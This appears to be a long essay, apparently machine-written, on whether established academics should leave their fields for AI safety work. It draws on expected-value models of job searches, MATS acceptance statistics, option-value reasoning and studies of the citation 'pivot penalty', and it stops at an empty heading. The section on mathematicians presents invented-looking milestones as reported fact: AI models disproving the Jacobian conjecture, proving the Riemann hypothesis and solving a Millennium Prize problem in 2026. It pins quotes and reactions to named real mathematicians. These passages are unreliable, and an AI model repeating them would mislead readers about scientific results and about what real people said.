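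Krueger's own choice was less risky than it looks because he already worked in machine learning, so a department could count his safety papers as machine-learning research. A cell biologist can get part of this advantage by choosing a topic that researchers in both fields respect, such as testing how accurately AI models answer questions about dangerous pathogens, but a number theorist may find that harder.

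A tenured scientist can change subject without anyone's permission. The university may withhold pay rises, assign more teaching or take back laboratory space, but it can't normally dismiss a professor for working on an unfashionable problem. A mathematician who needs only time and a computer could start on AI safety next week. A biologist could too, but would have to keep existing grants going for as long as students and staff depended on them.

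Few academics are in that position. According to the AAUP, about 24% of American faculty held full-time tenured posts in autumn 2021, down from 39% in 1987. Around two-thirds were on contracts with no route to tenure. Someone on a three-year teaching contract has little job security to lose, and usually has less time for research and less standing with governments than the academics Krueger had in mind.

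### How safe is the money?

A tenured professor can keep a salary when a grant ends, but may not be able to keep the research group. In 2025 the Trump administration terminated thousands of research grants from NIH and the National Science Foundation, many of them partway through, and courts later restored some. The administration also proposed a 2026 budget that would have cut the foundation by 57% and NIH by about 40%. Congress rejected most of these cuts in early 2026, giving the foundation $8.75 billion, roughly 3% less than the year before, and keeping NIH's budget about level.

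The final budgets were therefore far better than scientists had feared, but that doesn't help a researcher who has lost a grant. Avigad (2026) describes a similar mixture in mathematics in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*. The foundation had a difficult year but still launched a new institute for computer-aided reasoning in autumn 2025.

Canada offers some AI researchers steadier funding through the government-supported Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which give professors long-term support for research and for training students. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* announces six new holders, including two at McGill who work on robotics and on responsible AI. Krueger has held a chair since 2025, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*, and his research is explicitly about the risk of human extinction. The chairs are only for AI researchers, so a Canadian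 botanist would have to move into AI research before they could hold one.

American professors who move to AI safety may also struggle to get government funding. Transformer reports that federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research, so a professor who wants to pay two students and a postdoc to work on it will probably have to ask the same private donors as everyone else. If the donors refuse, the professor still has a university salary, but the postdoc doesn't have that protection.

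The share of a professor's salary that the university pays also varies. A mathematician typically gets nine months' pay from the university and uses grants for the summer, while some medical schools expect professors to raise much of their own salary. When a grant ends at one of those schools, the professor may keep a title and an office but only a fraction of the old income. Anyone counting on a post to outlast their grants should check how much of their pay the university guarantees.

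### What mathematicians now expect

AI may also reduce the value of the career that a university post protects. Mathematicians have met this problem early. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, shortly before the International Congress of Mathematicians and just after ChatGPT had solved two other major problems. A few months earlier, any one of these results would have been enough to win a young mathematician a tenure-track job. The mathematician Terence Tao told the congress that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices".

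In August, Schneier's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* argued that AI models were far less capable than experienced academic mathematicians and that the profession was safe in the short term. The first claim became harder to defend in November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years, after about six weeks' work. A month earlier, Tao had guessed that people and AI would solve it together around 2050. The proof runs to some 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and mathematicians have yet to understand it, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on young mathematicians' reactions to AI.

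Three graduate students in MIT's mathematics department had already asked their peers what they expected. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives the main results for the 268 people who replied:

| Question | Worse | Better |
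| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with mid-July | about 70% | 9% |
| Difficulty of getting a tenured job | 76% | 7% |
| Motivation to do research | 77% | 10% |

The 70% includes everyone whose chance of staying fell, so someone who went from 95% to 90% counts the same as someone who has decided to quit. DeepTech says that the survey began as a small questionnaire for a letter to the MIT department about the trouble AI was causing, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. On the other hand, they answered before the Riemann proof, which is unlikely to have made them more optimistic.

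Established mathematicians are more pessimistic about their role than about their salaries. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that after AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin wrote that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono told about 150 people at Berkeley that students might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. The audience was angry, and Ono was not neutral, since he had left academia for an AI start-up. Tsimerman has also said he doubts the profession will survive in its present form, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Daniel Litt described a worst case in which AI produces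 so much advanced research that there is little incentive to keep human experts, though he thinks this is unlikely.

In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT give some practical reasons why university mathematics jobs may last longer than the old way of working. Students still want human teachers, and educational institutions change slowly. Donors have also endowed a noticeable share of mathematics posts, and universities generally can't use that money for anything else. These points are more reassuring for a professor at MIT than for one at a small public university with no endowed chairs, where the job depends on enough students choosing mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch themselves think no meaningful long-term prediction is possible.

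They also want departments to hire on the basis of talks, discussion and oral examination, not on papers alone. If tenure committees adopt the same idea, an assistant professor could spend four years building a record for one set of rules and then be judged by another. That makes waiting for tenure riskier than it was, at least in mathematics.

For tenured professors, the same forecasts are a reason both to move to AI safety and to keep their posts. If AI makes their old research less worthwhile, they lose less by giving it up. But if universities also stop hiring, a mathematician who resigns in 2027 may find no comparable job in 2030, while a colleague who switched to AI safety without resigning would still have a salary.

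## The case that most such moves are poor bets

A scientist who resigns to look for work in AI safety may search for a year and find nothing. MacKinlay (2025) built a small mathematical model of this gamble in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*. MacKinlay researches AI for science at Australia's national science agency. He argues that careers advisers, most prominently 80,000 Hours, can in good faith recommend moves that mostly fail, and that nobody has the data to judge whether so many failures are worthwhile.

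### What an attempt is worth

In the model, Alice is a senior software engineer in her mid-30s who gives about a tenth of her income to charity. She stops work to look for a job in AI safety and can afford to search for ℓ years (her runway). Openings appear at random, an average of λ a year, and she wins each one with probability p, so she gets an average of λp offers a year. Searching costs her c a year, mainly in lost pay. The new job would be worth Δu a year more to her than the old one. This includes both her salary and the good she would do, so she has to put a dollar value on her impact and subtract the donations she would stop making. She discounts the future at a rate of ρ a year.

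If the new job's advantage lasts indefinitely, it is worth Δu/ρ when she starts. At a 10% discount rate, for instance, an extra $30,000 a year is worth $300,000. Each year of searching therefore brings an expected gain of λpΔu/ρ and costs c. The chance that she is still searching at time t is e^(−λpt), and a dollar at time t is worth e^(−ρt) today. Adding these up over the whole runway gives the expected length of the search, with later months counting for less. The value of the attempt is that length multiplied by the yearly gain minus the yearly cost:

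V = (1 − e^(−(ρ+λp)ℓ)) / (ρ+λp) × (λpΔu/ρ − c)

The first part is always positive, so the attempt is worthwhile only if λpΔu/ρ is greater than c, which means p must be above cρ/(λΔu), the break-even chance of winning each opening. Having more savings to live on doesn't change the break-even chance, but it increases the expected gain when p is above it and the expected loss when p is below it.

In MacKinlay's example, a failed six-month search costs Alice $25,000, a rate of $50,000 a year. That works out at about $690 per opening (cρ/λ). To make the search worthwhile, her chance of getting the job at each opening (p), multiplied by how much more the new job is worth to her per year (Δu), has to exceed that figure. If the new job were worth $23,000 a year more to her than the old one, she would need only a 3% chance at each opening. In MacKinlay's own worked example, she breaks even although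 she will probably fail to find a job, so it can be rational to attempt a move that will probably fail.

The answer depends heavily on the value Alice puts on her impact. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* tries to calculate that value for an early-career researcher and concludes that it is very high even under sceptical assumptions about AI, but its author later found that one figure had no known source and warned that others were probably wrong too. The formula can't correct an inflated estimate of one's own importance. Someone who valued their impact at $3 million a year could justify applying for almost anything, because the break-even chance would be a small fraction of 1%.

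### A professor who resigns

MacKinlay assumes that Alice goes back to her old job if her savings run out, and he admits that this is optimistic. A professor who has resigned usually can't go back. We can extend the model by subtracting e^(−(ρ+λp)ℓ) × L, where L is what the professor loses if the search fails and the old post is gone. The exponential is the chance of still having no job when the savings run out, discounted because the loss comes later.

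In an invented example, four suitable openings appear each year, the professor has a 15% chance at each, and the new job is worth $30,000 a year more than the old one. Searching costs $100,000 a year, the discount rate is 10%, and the professor's savings last one year. The chance of finding a job in that time is about 45%. If the search fails and there is no post to return to, the professor loses $500,000.

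| Situation (all numbers invented) | Value of the attempt |
| --- | --- |
| Can return to the old post | +$57,500 |
| Has resigned | −$191,000 |
| Has resigned, with savings for three years | +$39,000 |
| Has resigned, with a 30% chance at each opening | +$9,000 |
| Can return, but the new job has a 20% chance of ending each year | −$29,000 |

The professor's chances in the job market are the same in the first two rows. Only the right to go back differs, and it changes the value by almost $250,000. The break-even chance at each opening is about 8% with a right of return and 29% without one. Any L above roughly $116,000 makes the original attempt a bad bet, so the decision depends largely on whether anyone in the home field would hire the professor again.

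The third row shows that the runway matters when returning is impossible, because someone who can keep searching is less likely to end up with neither career. But the professor would need $300,000 to search for three years, and L would probably grow as papers and contacts went out of date.

In the last row, the job lasts only five years on average, so its advantage is worth Δu/(ρ + 0.2), or $100,000 instead of $300,000. The attempt then leaves the professor worse off on average, even though they can always go back for free. A professor who had resigned, and who lost $500,000 if the search failed or the new job ended, would be about $421,000 worse off on average. Whether a 20% yearly chance of the job ending is too high depends on how steady AI safety funding is.

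MacKinlay also warns that treating applications as independent is too optimistic, because a person who doesn't suit one employer may not suit the next. Suppose the professor is equally likely to have a 30% chance at every opening or no chance at any. The average is still 15%, but the chance of finding a job within the year drops from 45% to 35%, and the value with a right of return drops from $57,500 to about $25,000. Several early rejections would then be evidence that the professor has no chance, so the professor should probably stop searching before the money runs out.

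He also leaves out risk aversion. Most people would feel a loss of $500,000 more than a gain of the same size, especially if they have children or a mortgage, so a move with an expected value slightly above zero may still be a bad idea.

### The next-best applicant

So far Δu has included all the good that Alice would do in the new job. But if she hadn't applied, the employer would normally have hired somebody else. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what she achieves and what that person would have achieved. If that person is nearly as good as she is, her counterfactual impact may be very small even if her work is excellent.

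How much she adds depends on how unequal the applicants are. Suppose there are ten jobs and the average applicant would do 100 units of good a year. In the version MacKinlay calls light-tailed, applicants differ but nobody is hundreds of times better than the rest (technically, their impact follows an exponential distribution). If employers pick the ten best of 100 applicants, the average hire does about 326 units. Without that hire, the job would have gone to someone who does about 226, so the gain is only 100. With 1,000 applicants, the average hire does about 556 units and the runner-up 456, so the gain is still 100. More competition gives employers better staff but doesn't increase how much each hire adds.

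The result changes if impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people are far better than everyone else. Being hired from a very large pool of applicants is then a sign that the person may be one of those few, and their lead over the runner-up grows with the size of the pool. MacKinlay describes the inequality with a number α, which is closer to 1 when the inequality is more extreme. In a large pool, the person hired adds roughly 1/α of their total impact beyond what the runner-up would have achieved. At α = 2 that is half, and ten times as many applicants make the gain about three times as large.

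Inequality among researchers also determines how many people should try. With a fixed number of jobs, each additional applicant gives employers a slightly better choice but also means one more person fails. In the light-tailed example, the hundredth applicant improves the total by about 10 units a year and the thousandth by about 1, so encouraging more people soon becomes wasteful. In a heavy-tailed field, the benefit shrinks much more slowly, and finding a few exceptional researchers may justify thousands of failures.

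But individuals won't stop applying at the point that is best for the field. In one heavy-tailed case, MacKinlay put the best number of applicants at around 30,000 and the number who would find it worth applying at over 400,000. A later revision lowered the figures to about 11,600 and 178,000, which makes the mismatch slightly larger proportionally. These figures come from a toy model and are not estimates of the real field. In his light-tailed cases, the field would have too few applicants, because Alice's pay cut and lost donations outweigh anything she would add, and people who reasoned like this would hardly apply at all.

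The overcrowding happens because Alice's cost per opening is only about $690, while the public loses the $18,000 a year she used to donate. That comparison is a little unfair, because $18,000 is a full year's donations and she searches for six months at most. But if a professor left, the public would lose research, teaching and supervision, which could easily be worth more than Alice's donations.

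Researchers can also donate instead of moving. MacKinlay points out that Alice could give the $25,000 to AI safety organisations rather than spend it on a search that may fail. A commenter on *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, an account by someone looking for this kind of work late in his career, advised him to keep his job and donate because his chances would fall as he aged. The writer agreed that donating might do more good, but said he was tired of his job and wanted to be personally involved. Those are legitimate reasons to change careers, but an adviser who recommends moving purely for its impact can't count them.

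### What applicants' chances look like

The best public figures come from the training programme MATS. It is a fellowship lasting a few months, so its acceptance rate is not the chance of getting a permanent job, but many people use it as a way into the field. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these numbers for the summer 2026 programme:

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
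| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one research group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Applicants could choose several tracks. Offers went to about 6.4% of those who chose experimental work, 5.2% for theory, 3.8% for policy and strategy, and 2.2% for computing infrastructure. A mathematician would therefore not find theory less competitive than experimental work.

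The competition used to be much weaker. In *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a forum discussion, someone writing on behalf of MATS said that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who finished the application. If a friend tells an established researcher that it was easy to get in, that may no longer be true, depending on when the friend applied.

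Rejection isn't always final. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) found that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and that they did better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them passed the early stages. They may have improved in the meantime, or perhaps only the stronger candidates reapplied.

Employers are also much worse at judging talent than in MacKinlay's model, where they see exactly how good everyone is. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* compared three groups of fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the differences in ratings. A timed coding test predicted who got in but not who did well. Each comparison covers only 37 to 58 people, all of them good enough to be admitted, so applications may be better at separating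 strong candidates from hopeless ones. Even so, luck evidently plays a large part near the cut-off. One rejection is therefore limited evidence about a professor's ability, and a professor who is accepted may have displaced somebody just as good.

Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four groups of fellows. This barely supports the idea that more competition for places uncovers exceptional people, but doesn't refute it. Mentors may expect more of each new group, and a ten-point scale can't show that one fellow is a hundred times as useful as another.

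Outcomes for people who try to enter the field are harder to find. *Apply to MATS 9.0* reports that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. A MATS survey with 123 replies also found most alumni in such work, though MATS cautions that successful alumni were more likely to answer. Both figures leave out the many applicants who never got a place, so a professor can't use them to estimate how likely the whole move is to succeed.

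In interviews published on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people in AI safety, thirteen professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described entering the field as the most complicated career change they had made. They came from technology, policy, law, operations and similar work. One senior candidate went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. At least three interviewees had left stable, well-paid jobs, and seven had reached a point where they felt they couldn't keep trying. Three had won a transition grant or a paid fellowship.

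The interviews can't provide a success rate, because most of the job-seekers came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers, and the interviewers didn't separate people who had found work from those still looking. The interviews do show how much people with good careers behind them can lose during a job search.

A near miss can make it harder to stop searching. The job-seeker who wrote *I got into AI at the worst time possible* sometimes did temporary work for an underfunded organisation or reached the final interview at large AI companies. The writer couldn't tell whether to persist, and feared that old jobs in software engineering and cybersecurity wouldn't come back. Unlike the searcher in the model, who knows p and has a runway fixed in advance, real people revise both after every encouraging interview, and may go on spending savings they had meant to keep.

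### Is talent scarce?

Recruiters often say the field needs more people. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* calls reducing the risks from powerful AI one of the world's most "talent-constrained challenges" and invites people from all career stages. MATS's advice to applicants lists senior researchers and technical leads among its past fellows. If experienced people really are scarce, the next-best applicant may be much worse than a professor who moves, so the professor could add a great deal.

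This is hard to reconcile with the number of applicants. One organisation in the Forum interviews received 670 applications for a single post. Yet jobs in the field can stay open for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. Both accounts may be accurate, because there can be hundreds of applicants for every job but very few who could lead a research programme without supervision.

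The interviews contain evidence for each view. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to go further, which suggests that a successful applicant would have a strong runner-up. Another organisation found that candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. If trials often turn out like that, good people are scarcer than CVs suggest, but a long career isn't a reliable sign of ability.

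A shortage of supervisors would help a senior researcher more than a shortage of junior staff would. The summer 2026 MATS programme had about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, so the number of mentors limits how many people it can train. But MATS has also become selective about mentors. According to the forum discussion that gave its acceptance rates, it took every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. A professor who has supervised twenty students in another field can't assume that MATS would want them to supervise safety research straight away.

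The stronger reply to MacKinlay is that the average acceptance rate mostly reflects applicants with much thinner records than a proven researcher's. In the invented example, doubling the chance of success at each opening from 15% to 30% turned a loss of $191,000 into a small gain, even for someone who had resigned.

Data from MATS gives some support to the case that most such moves are poor bets. Established researchers have plenty of publications, and MATS found that a publication record was the most consistent sign of how well fellows would do. But references from AI safety organisations counted for more than other references in selection, and researchers from outside the field are less likely to have them. For its experimental track, MATS also multiplied an applicant's research skill score by 0.6 if their experience was distant from the work they had applied for. Research skill made up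 half the total score, so a biologist with perfect marks could lose a fifth of the total before anyone considered the application in detail.

Seniority alone seems to help less than many senior people expect. *Predictors of success in hiring CEA's full stack engineer* describes a hiring round at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, which hired about 3.5% of 85 applicants. Candidates with substantial experience, some of it at prestigious employers, often failed, while some with little experience or formal education got through. This was one small round for an engineering job, and the centre is not an AI safety employer, so it is weak evidence about research posts. The MATS acceptance rates don't separate professors from recent graduates either. A professor who claims far better odds than average may well be right, but will need evidence from their own applications.

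### When it pays to wait

A move can also be a poor bet now and a good one next year. Economists have studied this problem in other settings since at least 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published papers on irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. If people will learn more about the area's value over time, they should be more reluctant to develop it than its expected value alone suggests, because preserving it lets them use what they learn. The benefit of being able to decide later is called option value.

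Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that builds a factory gives up the option of waiting for better information, so the expected profit has to cover that loss as well as the cost of building. Resigning from a tenured post resembles building the factory, because the professor can usually resign next year but can't undo a resignation.

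In an invented two-period example, a professor thinks there is a 40% chance of being well suited to AI safety. Moving is worth $300,000 if so and costs $150,000 if not. Resigning today has an expected value of 0.4 × $300,000 − 0.6 × $150,000 = $30,000, which looks like a reason to go.

Suppose the professor can instead spend a year working part-time on a safety project and find out for certain whether the move would succeed. Waiting reduces the value of a successful move by a tenth, to $270,000. The professor will move only if the answer is yes, so waiting is worth 0.4 × $270,000 = $108,000. That is $78,000 more than the value of resigning today, which was already positive.

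Resigning now is better than waiting if a year's delay would destroy more than three-quarters of the benefit of a successful move. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within two or three years might believe that it would. Waiting also has no advantage if the professor spends the year running the old laboratory exactly as before, learns nothing about safety research, and starts a year later.

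If the university agrees to hold the post open, a failed move might cost $10,000 instead of $150,000. Trying now would then be worth 0.4 × $300,000 − 0.6 × $10,000 = $114,000, slightly more than waiting. Working in the field full-time is usually the best way to find out whether one is good at it, so an early trial has more option value than waiting, as long as the professor can come back.

*Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* makes a similar comparison between rushing into a new field and preparing slowly. If the time left is short, rushing achieves 5 units and preparing achieves nothing. If there is more time, rushing achieves 2 and preparing achieves 50. With even odds, preparing wins by 25 to 3.5, and rushing is better only for someone more than about 91% confident that time is short. That threshold depends heavily on the figure of 50, and would fall to about 62% if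 preparing achieved 10 instead. That is still a lot of confidence in a short deadline, but some people in AI safety have it.

MacKinlay advises people to look first for evidence that is easy to get, for example by applying for a few jobs before leaving their present one, and to treat a refused transition grant as a warning. Following this advice avoids most of the losses in his model. Someone who applies from a secure job loses little by searching and keeps that job if nobody makes an offer, so the search is worthwhile even if the chance at each opening is small.

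A professor who resigns to accept a job offer still risks losing the new job. With the invented figures used earlier, the professor gains $30,000 a year by moving and loses $500,000 if the job disappears, so the move pays only if the chance of losing the job is below 6% a year (30,000/500,000). That limit would be higher if the professor could quickly find another safety job, which depends on how much of their expertise is useful outside the first one.

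## How well expertise carries over to a new field

When scientists move into work distant from their earlier research, other researchers tend to cite the new work less. Ryan Hill, Dashun Wang, Benjamin Jones and colleagues call this the pivot penalty. Their study, published in Nature in May 2025, covered about 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. AI safety hardly existed as a field in those years, so a biologist or mathematician considering the move has to infer their prospects from moves into other fields.

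### Measuring a change of field

According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*, Hill and colleagues judged how far a paper was from its author's past work by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited before. The more the two sets differed, the larger the pivot. They did something similar for 1.7 million American patents, using technology codes instead of journals.

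A standard way to quantify such a comparison is one minus the cosine similarity. Each set of references is treated as a vector whose coordinates are the numbers of citations to each journal. The similarity is found by multiplying the two counts for each journal, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It is 1 if both sets cite the same journals in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no journal in common.

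Suppose a cell biologist's earlier papers cited a cell-biology journal 80 times and a general science journal 60 times. The arrow for those papers has length √(80² + 60²) = 100. She now writes a paper on whether AI models give accurate advice about laboratory work, and cites the cell-biology journal 3 times and a machine-learning journal 4 times, which gives an arrow of length 5. Only the cell-biology journal appears in both sets of citations, so the similarity is (80 × 3)/(100 × 5) = 0.48 and the pivot is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52.

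| References in the new paper | Similarity | Pivot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to cell biology, 3 to general science | 1 | 0 |
| 3 to cell biology, 4 to machine learning | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 7 to machine learning | 0 | 1 |

A measure like this depends on what a researcher cites, which is only loosely related to what they can do. The paper in the last row would count as the largest possible pivot even if the biologist wrote it using the same experimental design and statistics she had used for ten years.

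### How large the penalty is

Physics World reports that 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' previous work had a high impact, compared with 2.2% of the papers furthest from it. "High impact" means being in the top 5% for citations among papers from the same field and year, so the average rate is about 5%. Patents showed a similar trend.

Part of this gap could arise because weaker researchers move more often, so Hill and colleagues also compared papers by the same person. Physics World reports that low-pivot work was 2.1% more likely to have a high impact and high-pivot work 1.8% less likely, but doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes. If they are percentage points, the gap is 3.9 points, or three-quarters of the original 5.2. If they are relative changes, the gap is tiny. The comparison also can't rule out that people move when their old research is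 going badly.

Seniority doesn't seem to protect scientists from the pivot penalty, which appeared at every career stage and among both more and less productive scientists. The penalty has also become more noticeable over time, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. A scientist who moves now may therefore face a larger penalty than the average for 1970 to 2015.

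At these rates, a scientist who writes 20 papers, each succeeding independently, has about a 79% chance of at least one high-impact paper if all are low-pivot and 36% if all are high-pivot. But a single move to AI safety wouldn't produce 20 high-pivot papers. The scientist's fifth safety paper would be compared with a record that already included four others, so it would count as a much smaller pivot. The 36% figure is therefore too pessimistic for someone who persists, unless the early papers go so badly that they never get to write the later ones.

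Whether a move is worthwhile also depends on how much more valuable the new work is. The low-pivot rate is about 3.4 times the high-pivot rate, so if citations were a fair measure of success, a scientist would break even by moving to a problem where a successful paper was worth 3.4 times as much. Many people who favour leaving now would put the ratio far higher. Someone who thinks safety research is only twice as valuable as their present work would, by this measure, do better to stay.

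### The pandemic as a test

In 2020 researchers from many fields turned to COVID-19 at short notice. Hill and colleagues compared 83,000 papers on the disease with 2.63 million other papers from the same year. The COVID-19 papers had a higher impact than average, but the further their authors had moved from their previous research, the lower the impact was. Even extreme interest in the subject did not make up for the citations lost by switching, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* (2025).

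This evidence is useful because the pandemic gave many scientists the same reason to change fields at once. The penalty is therefore less likely than in an ordinary year to come from scientists leaving projects that were already failing, though they still chose whether to work on the virus.

*Loss of New Ideas* (2021) gives a more favourable picture of their output. Roughly a third of the scientists who replied to this survey had worked on COVID-related research in 2020, and their working hours, publications, submissions and new projects had hardly changed from before the pandemic. Across the whole sample, the share who started no new project rose from about 9% in 2019 to 27% in 2020, so most of the decline in new projects must have been among scientists who worked on other subjects. Moving to an urgent subject evidently didn't stop people from producing papers. But universities may have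 been more willing to keep laboratories open for work on the virus, and the survey doesn't show how good the papers were.

AI safety resembles COVID-19 research in some ways. Many people entering the field think the problem is urgent, funders are willing to pay newcomers, and there are too few specialists to do all the work. If demand works the same way in both fields, a scientist's first safety papers might get more attention than their usual work, but less than papers on the same subject by someone from machine learning.

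The comparison is a weaker guide to what happens later. The COVID-19 papers came out within a year of the start of the pandemic, so newcomers had had only months to learn the subject. A scientist who moves to AI safety may have five or ten years to catch up, unless the upheaval comes first. Scientists who worked on the virus could also usually keep their jobs and go back to their old research, so a disappointing paper harmed them much less than a failed move would harm someone who had resigned.

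A physicist who modelled infections in 2020 was competing with epidemiologists who had decades of experience. Hardly anyone has worked on AI safety for decades, so a newcomer should be at less of a disadvantage. However, COVID-19 research included many well-defined tasks for which scientists already had good methods, such as testing whether a drug worked, while people who work on alignment still disagree about what a solution would look like. An outsider may find it easier to contribute a new idea to alignment, but harder to tell whether the idea is any good.

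### Physicists who changed topic and did better

A study of physicists by Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021), *Become a better you*, seems to contradict the pivot penalty. They used papers published in the journals of the American Physical Society between 1976 and 2009. For every physicist with at least 16 papers, they measured how much the topics differed between the first eight and the last eight, using one minus the cosine similarity across 67 branches of physics. They then compared how many citations the early and late papers received within two years of publication, adjusting for each year's average.

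The physicists who had changed topic most were the most likely to have improved their citations, and they also improved more on average. This held after the researchers adjusted for how often people cite papers in each branch, so moves to fashionable areas don't fully explain it. Changing topic made no difference to how quickly people published, once the analysis allowed for how many papers they had written in total.

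The correlation between change of topic and the share of physicists who improved was 0.78, and it rose to 0.92 when the researchers compared neighbouring groups of eight papers. Both figures describe averages for groups of physicists who had moved about the same distance. Averaging hides most of the differences between individuals, so the result of moving would be much harder to predict for a single physicist.

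A more serious problem is survivorship bias, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The study includes only people who changed topic and then published enough in the new area. It covers 14,726 physicists out of about 200,000 authors in the data, or roughly 7%. Suppose 100 physicists change topic. Forty establish themselves and get 50% more citations per paper, while the other sixty get 40% fewer and soon stop publishing. The average across all 100 is a 4% fall, but a study of only the first forty would show a 50% rise.

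The data also can't include anyone who left physics completely. A physicist who moved to AI safety mid-career would normally have stopped publishing in the society's journals, so the most distant moves in the study are from one branch of physics to another.

### Many small moves

The two studies can both be right, because Hill and colleagues compared each paper with the work that came before it, while Yu and colleagues compared the two ends of a career. Yu and colleagues also found that nearly all physicists who had moved a long way overall had also moved between neighbouring groups of papers, and inferred that big changes probably happen gradually. A physicist who moves slightly with each paper may be in a different subject after ten years without ever having written a high-pivot paper.

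A physicist who studies disordered materials could move into AI safety by first using the same mathematics to describe how neural networks learn, and then asking which of those results help to predict dangerous behaviour. Daniel Murfet took this kind of route from algebraic geometry. In *The rise and rise of interdisciplinary research*, Hazra et al. (2019) examined citations between physics, mathematics and computer science from 1995 to 2017. They noticed a growing interest in machine learning among physicists and mathematicians, and thought it might reflect work on the field's mathematical foundations. The citations suggest that some of the ideas were close enough to use, but they don't show that anyone changed field.

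Wang similarly told Physics World that researchers should change fields strategically, for example by anchoring new work in the conventions of either their old field or their new one. The biologist in the example above did this by testing AI models on laboratory work, which she could judge better than most computer scientists.

But changing fields gradually takes years, so it suits someone who can keep a university post and expects AI to develop slowly. Someone who expects upheaval in three years may have time for only one or two intermediate papers, and would probably face the full penalty.

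A researcher could also work on two subjects at once, though how well this works seems to depend on career stage. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) found that the most productive physicists switched between topics less than others did in the first 12 years of their careers, and more later. Established scientists may have more students and collaborators to keep several projects going, so switching may be a result of their productivity rather than a cause.

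Switching in this sense is different from leaving a field. As Yu and colleagues point out, a scientist who alternates between two topics for 16 papers switches constantly but ends up where they started. A scientist who writes eight papers on one topic and then eight on another switches only once, but changes direction completely. The finding about productive older scientists is therefore some encouragement for a tenured professor who wants to add a safety project to an existing group, but it is little evidence of how a professor who closes the group and leaves the field would fare.

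### Newcomers and their referees

The penalty might exist because established scientists lose the contacts and reputation they have built up. If so, people who have neither should be able to change fields without penalty. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. About 38.5% of the applicants wanted to study a different subject from their last degree.

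The distance between subjects was measured by comparing the vocabulary of published abstracts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average move had a distance of about 0.3, roughly the distance from physics to astronomy. Among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, a move of that size went with a chance of admission 0.8 percentage points lower, compared with an average chance of 15%. If the effect grows in proportion to distance, moving from psychology to neuroscience (0.64) would lower the chance by about 1.7 percentage points.

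These effects are small. Applicants with experience on an undergraduate research programme had a chance of admission 8 points higher, a difference ten times the size of the penalty for an average move. This may partly reflect the kind of student who gets onto such programmes, but it suggests that good evidence of research ability can more than make up for being an outsider.

The students who moved also took longer to finish. At any given time, a student who had made an average move was about 11% less likely to graduate than one who had stayed in the same subject. Those who moved published about as much as the others and were cited about as often, but they were no more likely to be among the most-cited fifth of their cohort. However, these results cover only people whom the university had admitted. If its admissions committees were good at rejecting weak candidates, the true disadvantage of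 moving would be larger.

Applicants could apparently reduce the penalty by having a referee who had published in the new field. An average move was associated with a chance of admission about 1.1 points lower without such a referee, and about 0.3 points lower with one. The difference wasn't statistically significant on the main measure of distance, but it was on both alternatives. Xiang and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems fair. A referee in the new field may reassure a committee that the applicant is serious, or the applicants who find one may already know more about the subject.

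An established scientist can do something similar by writing a first paper with an AI safety researcher, who can later vouch for them. MATS gives extra weight to references from safety organisations, so this would help with applications even if the paper attracted few citations. The co-author could also warn the newcomer when somebody has already tried an idea, which may be more valuable than the reference. Wang likewise recommends that institutions give researchers who change field money or protected time to explore, and pair them with established scholars in the new field.

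Xiang and colleagues conclude that losing a reputation can't be the only reason that changing fields puts people at a disadvantage, because doctoral applicants have little reputation to lose. Missing knowledge of the subject, or a committee's doubts about the applicant's fit, must also matter. An established scientist has the same gaps in knowledge as a student and also gives up a reputation, but has shown that they can finish a research project, which most of these applicants had not.

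### How much of this applies to AI safety

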